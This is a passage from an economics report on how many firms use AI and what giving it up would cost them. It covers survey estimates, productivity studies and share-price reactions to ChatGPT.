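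Robots are also expensive. Four or five cost about €460,000 in France, which helps to explain why small firms rarely bought any. A small shop can rent pricing software by the month, so software could spread through an industry much faster than robots did. The software may also be easier to give up, since the shop has no machine to write off.

The closest comparable research on AI, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also covers manufacturing. It used American data from 2017 and 2021 and found that AI reduced productivity and profitability at first, and that young firms coped better than old ones. Early adopters that got through this dip later grew faster on average. A manufacturer that gives up AI during the dip may therefore save money, while one that gives it up several years later may lose an advantage it has already paid for. The average for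 survivors overstates the benefit of adopting AI, because it leaves out firms that the dip put out of business.

Using a survey of American firms of all kinds, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues also found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that firms that used AI in more parts of their business reported better performance. But successful firms can more easily afford to try AI, and adopters can do better without taking sales from non-adopters. Many non-adopters may also have little to gain from AI. In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), firms with no plans to use AI most often said that it did not apply to their business.

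Neither the manufacturing study nor the survey shows whether non-adopters lost sales because rivals in their own industry adopted AI. Researchers could use the French method to find out, by calculating how much of each firm's competition comes from AI users and then following the firm's sales, margins and survival. They would need to include firms that closed, and to separate AI that sets prices from AI that cuts costs.

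### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question asked. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 American, British, German and Australian firms and found that 69% of the firms used AI. They also cite McKinsey's estimate of 88% for 2025. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits if they believe their competitors are adopting it. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys of groups such as executives can attract many impostors.

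The Census Bureau's figure was 3.7% in September 2023, but some of the increase since then comes from a change in the question. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks whether they use it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot to write adverts might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

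None of these figures measures how many firms delegate economic decisions to AI, since a firm can use AI every day and still have people choose its suppliers and set its prices. In the study by Yotzov and colleagues, the most common use of AI was generating text. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American firms using AI used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Purchasing, production and distribution were among the functions where firms used it least.

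The surveys can also miss decisions that firms have delegated to software. Bonney and colleagues warned in 2024 that firms may not know about AI inside a system they buy from a vendor. A landlord who uses rent-setting software might therefore report using no AI. Software that follows a simple rule, such as matching the lowest petrol price nearby, would not normally count as AI, even though the firm has delegated the decision.

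### How many firms stop using AI

In its regular questions, the Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it within six months, but not whether they have stopped using it. Changes in the published totals therefore show only the net effect of firms starting and stopping.

Gizmodo reported that AI use among American firms with more than 250 employees fell from about 14% to 12% in the summer of 2025. That fall alone does not show what share of firms stopped using AI. Of every 1,000 such firms, 20 might have stopped while none started, or 60 might have stopped while 40 others started. Some of the fall could also be chance, because different firms answer the survey every two weeks.

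The bureau contacts the same firms every 12 weeks for a year, so it could use the answers it already has to count firms that report using AI in one round and not in the next. It could then compare the later sales of firms that stopped with those of similar firms that continued. Only about 10% of firms responded when the bureau last asked detailed questions about AI, so it would have to check whether struggling firms were less likely to reply. It would also need to ask what replaced the AI, because some firms might have switched to ordinary software.

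### What the reported effects imply about withdrawal

In the study by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said that AI had not changed their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment. Almost a third of the firms did not use AI, so they would be expected to report no effect. But even among firms that did use it, at most about one in six reported a change in productivity.

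By contrast, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) and found productivity gains that varied between sectors. These results are compatible because a minority of firms with large gains can produce a positive average.

If AI has not raised a firm's productivity, it has probably not raised the firm's profit much, so the firm will usually lose little by giving up AI. Most firms could therefore probably stop using AI today at little cost, particularly if they use it mainly to draft text. This counts against the idea that competition already forces businesses in general to keep using AI.

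However, a firm can see no gain from AI and still be unable to give it up. The two travel agents in the earlier example were both worse off once both had bidding software, but either would have lost another $3m a year if it had stopped using the software while the other kept it. This is most likely in industries where most competitors have adopted AI, but it can't explain why firms report no effect in industries where few have.

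Averages can also hide large losses in a few industries. Suppose 95 firms in 100 would lose nothing by giving up AI and the other five would lose half their profit. The average loss would be only 2.5% of profit, even if those five were the only trading firms in the sample. Surveys would need to report results by industry and by type of decision to reveal this.

Small gains matter more to firms with thin margins. A firm with sales of $100m, profit of $10m and a wage bill of $40m could do the same work for about $550,000 less if its productivity rose by 1.4%. That saving equals 5.5% of its profit, and its managers might not notice it among the year's other changes. If the firm's profit were only $2m, giving up the saving would reduce that profit by more than a quarter.

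Executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. American executives expect 2.25%. Managers who have just invested in AI may be too hopeful, but if these forecasts are right, giving up AI will cost firms more than the last three years suggest.

Some firms that have cut staff because of AI may already find it hard to stop using it, since they would face the cost of rehiring. In *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, Etheridge and Morais used a survey of nearly 700 small and medium British firms from early 2026. Over half of the firms used AI, but only about one in ten had a system built for their own operations. Roughly a fifth of the firms with such a system had reduced staff because of AI, compared with 3% of those that used only general tools such as ChatGPT. The estimate of a fifth is rough because it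 represents only about 14 firms.

### What investors expected

Share prices give an early forecast of which companies would gain from AI. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) studied American companies after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, to score 19,265 work tasks by whether ChatGPT, or tools built on it, could at least halve the time each one took. They then used public profiles like those on LinkedIn to estimate how many people at each company did these tasks.

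Over the next two weeks, shares in the companies with the most exposed workforces earned about 0.4% more per day than shares in those with the least exposed. According to Yotzov and colleagues, a later version of the study puts the total gain at 5%. In finance and manufacturing, shares in the more exposed companies did better than shares in the less exposed ones, but in real estate they did worse. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest that new competitors might displace some established property companies.

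The study measures what AI could do for a company's staff, not whether the company used it. A highly exposed company might cut its costs, or it might find that customers could now do the work themselves. So the result does not show that investors expected non-adopters to fail, or that a company would lose 5% of its value by giving up AI. The same limitation applies to the fall in exposed Italian companies' shares during the ChatGPT block.

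Those investors could still be right despite the lack of reported productivity gains three years later. In the example of the firm with a 10% margin, a saving that its managers might have missed raised profit by 5.5%. Share prices also reflect profits many years ahead. A better check would compare the exposed companies' profit growth since then with that of less exposed companies in the same industry, and see whether the exposed real estate companies have fallen behind. If the exposed companies that adopted AI earned no more than those that did not, investors would have overestimated either the gains from AI or the share of those gains that companies could keep rather than pass on to customers.
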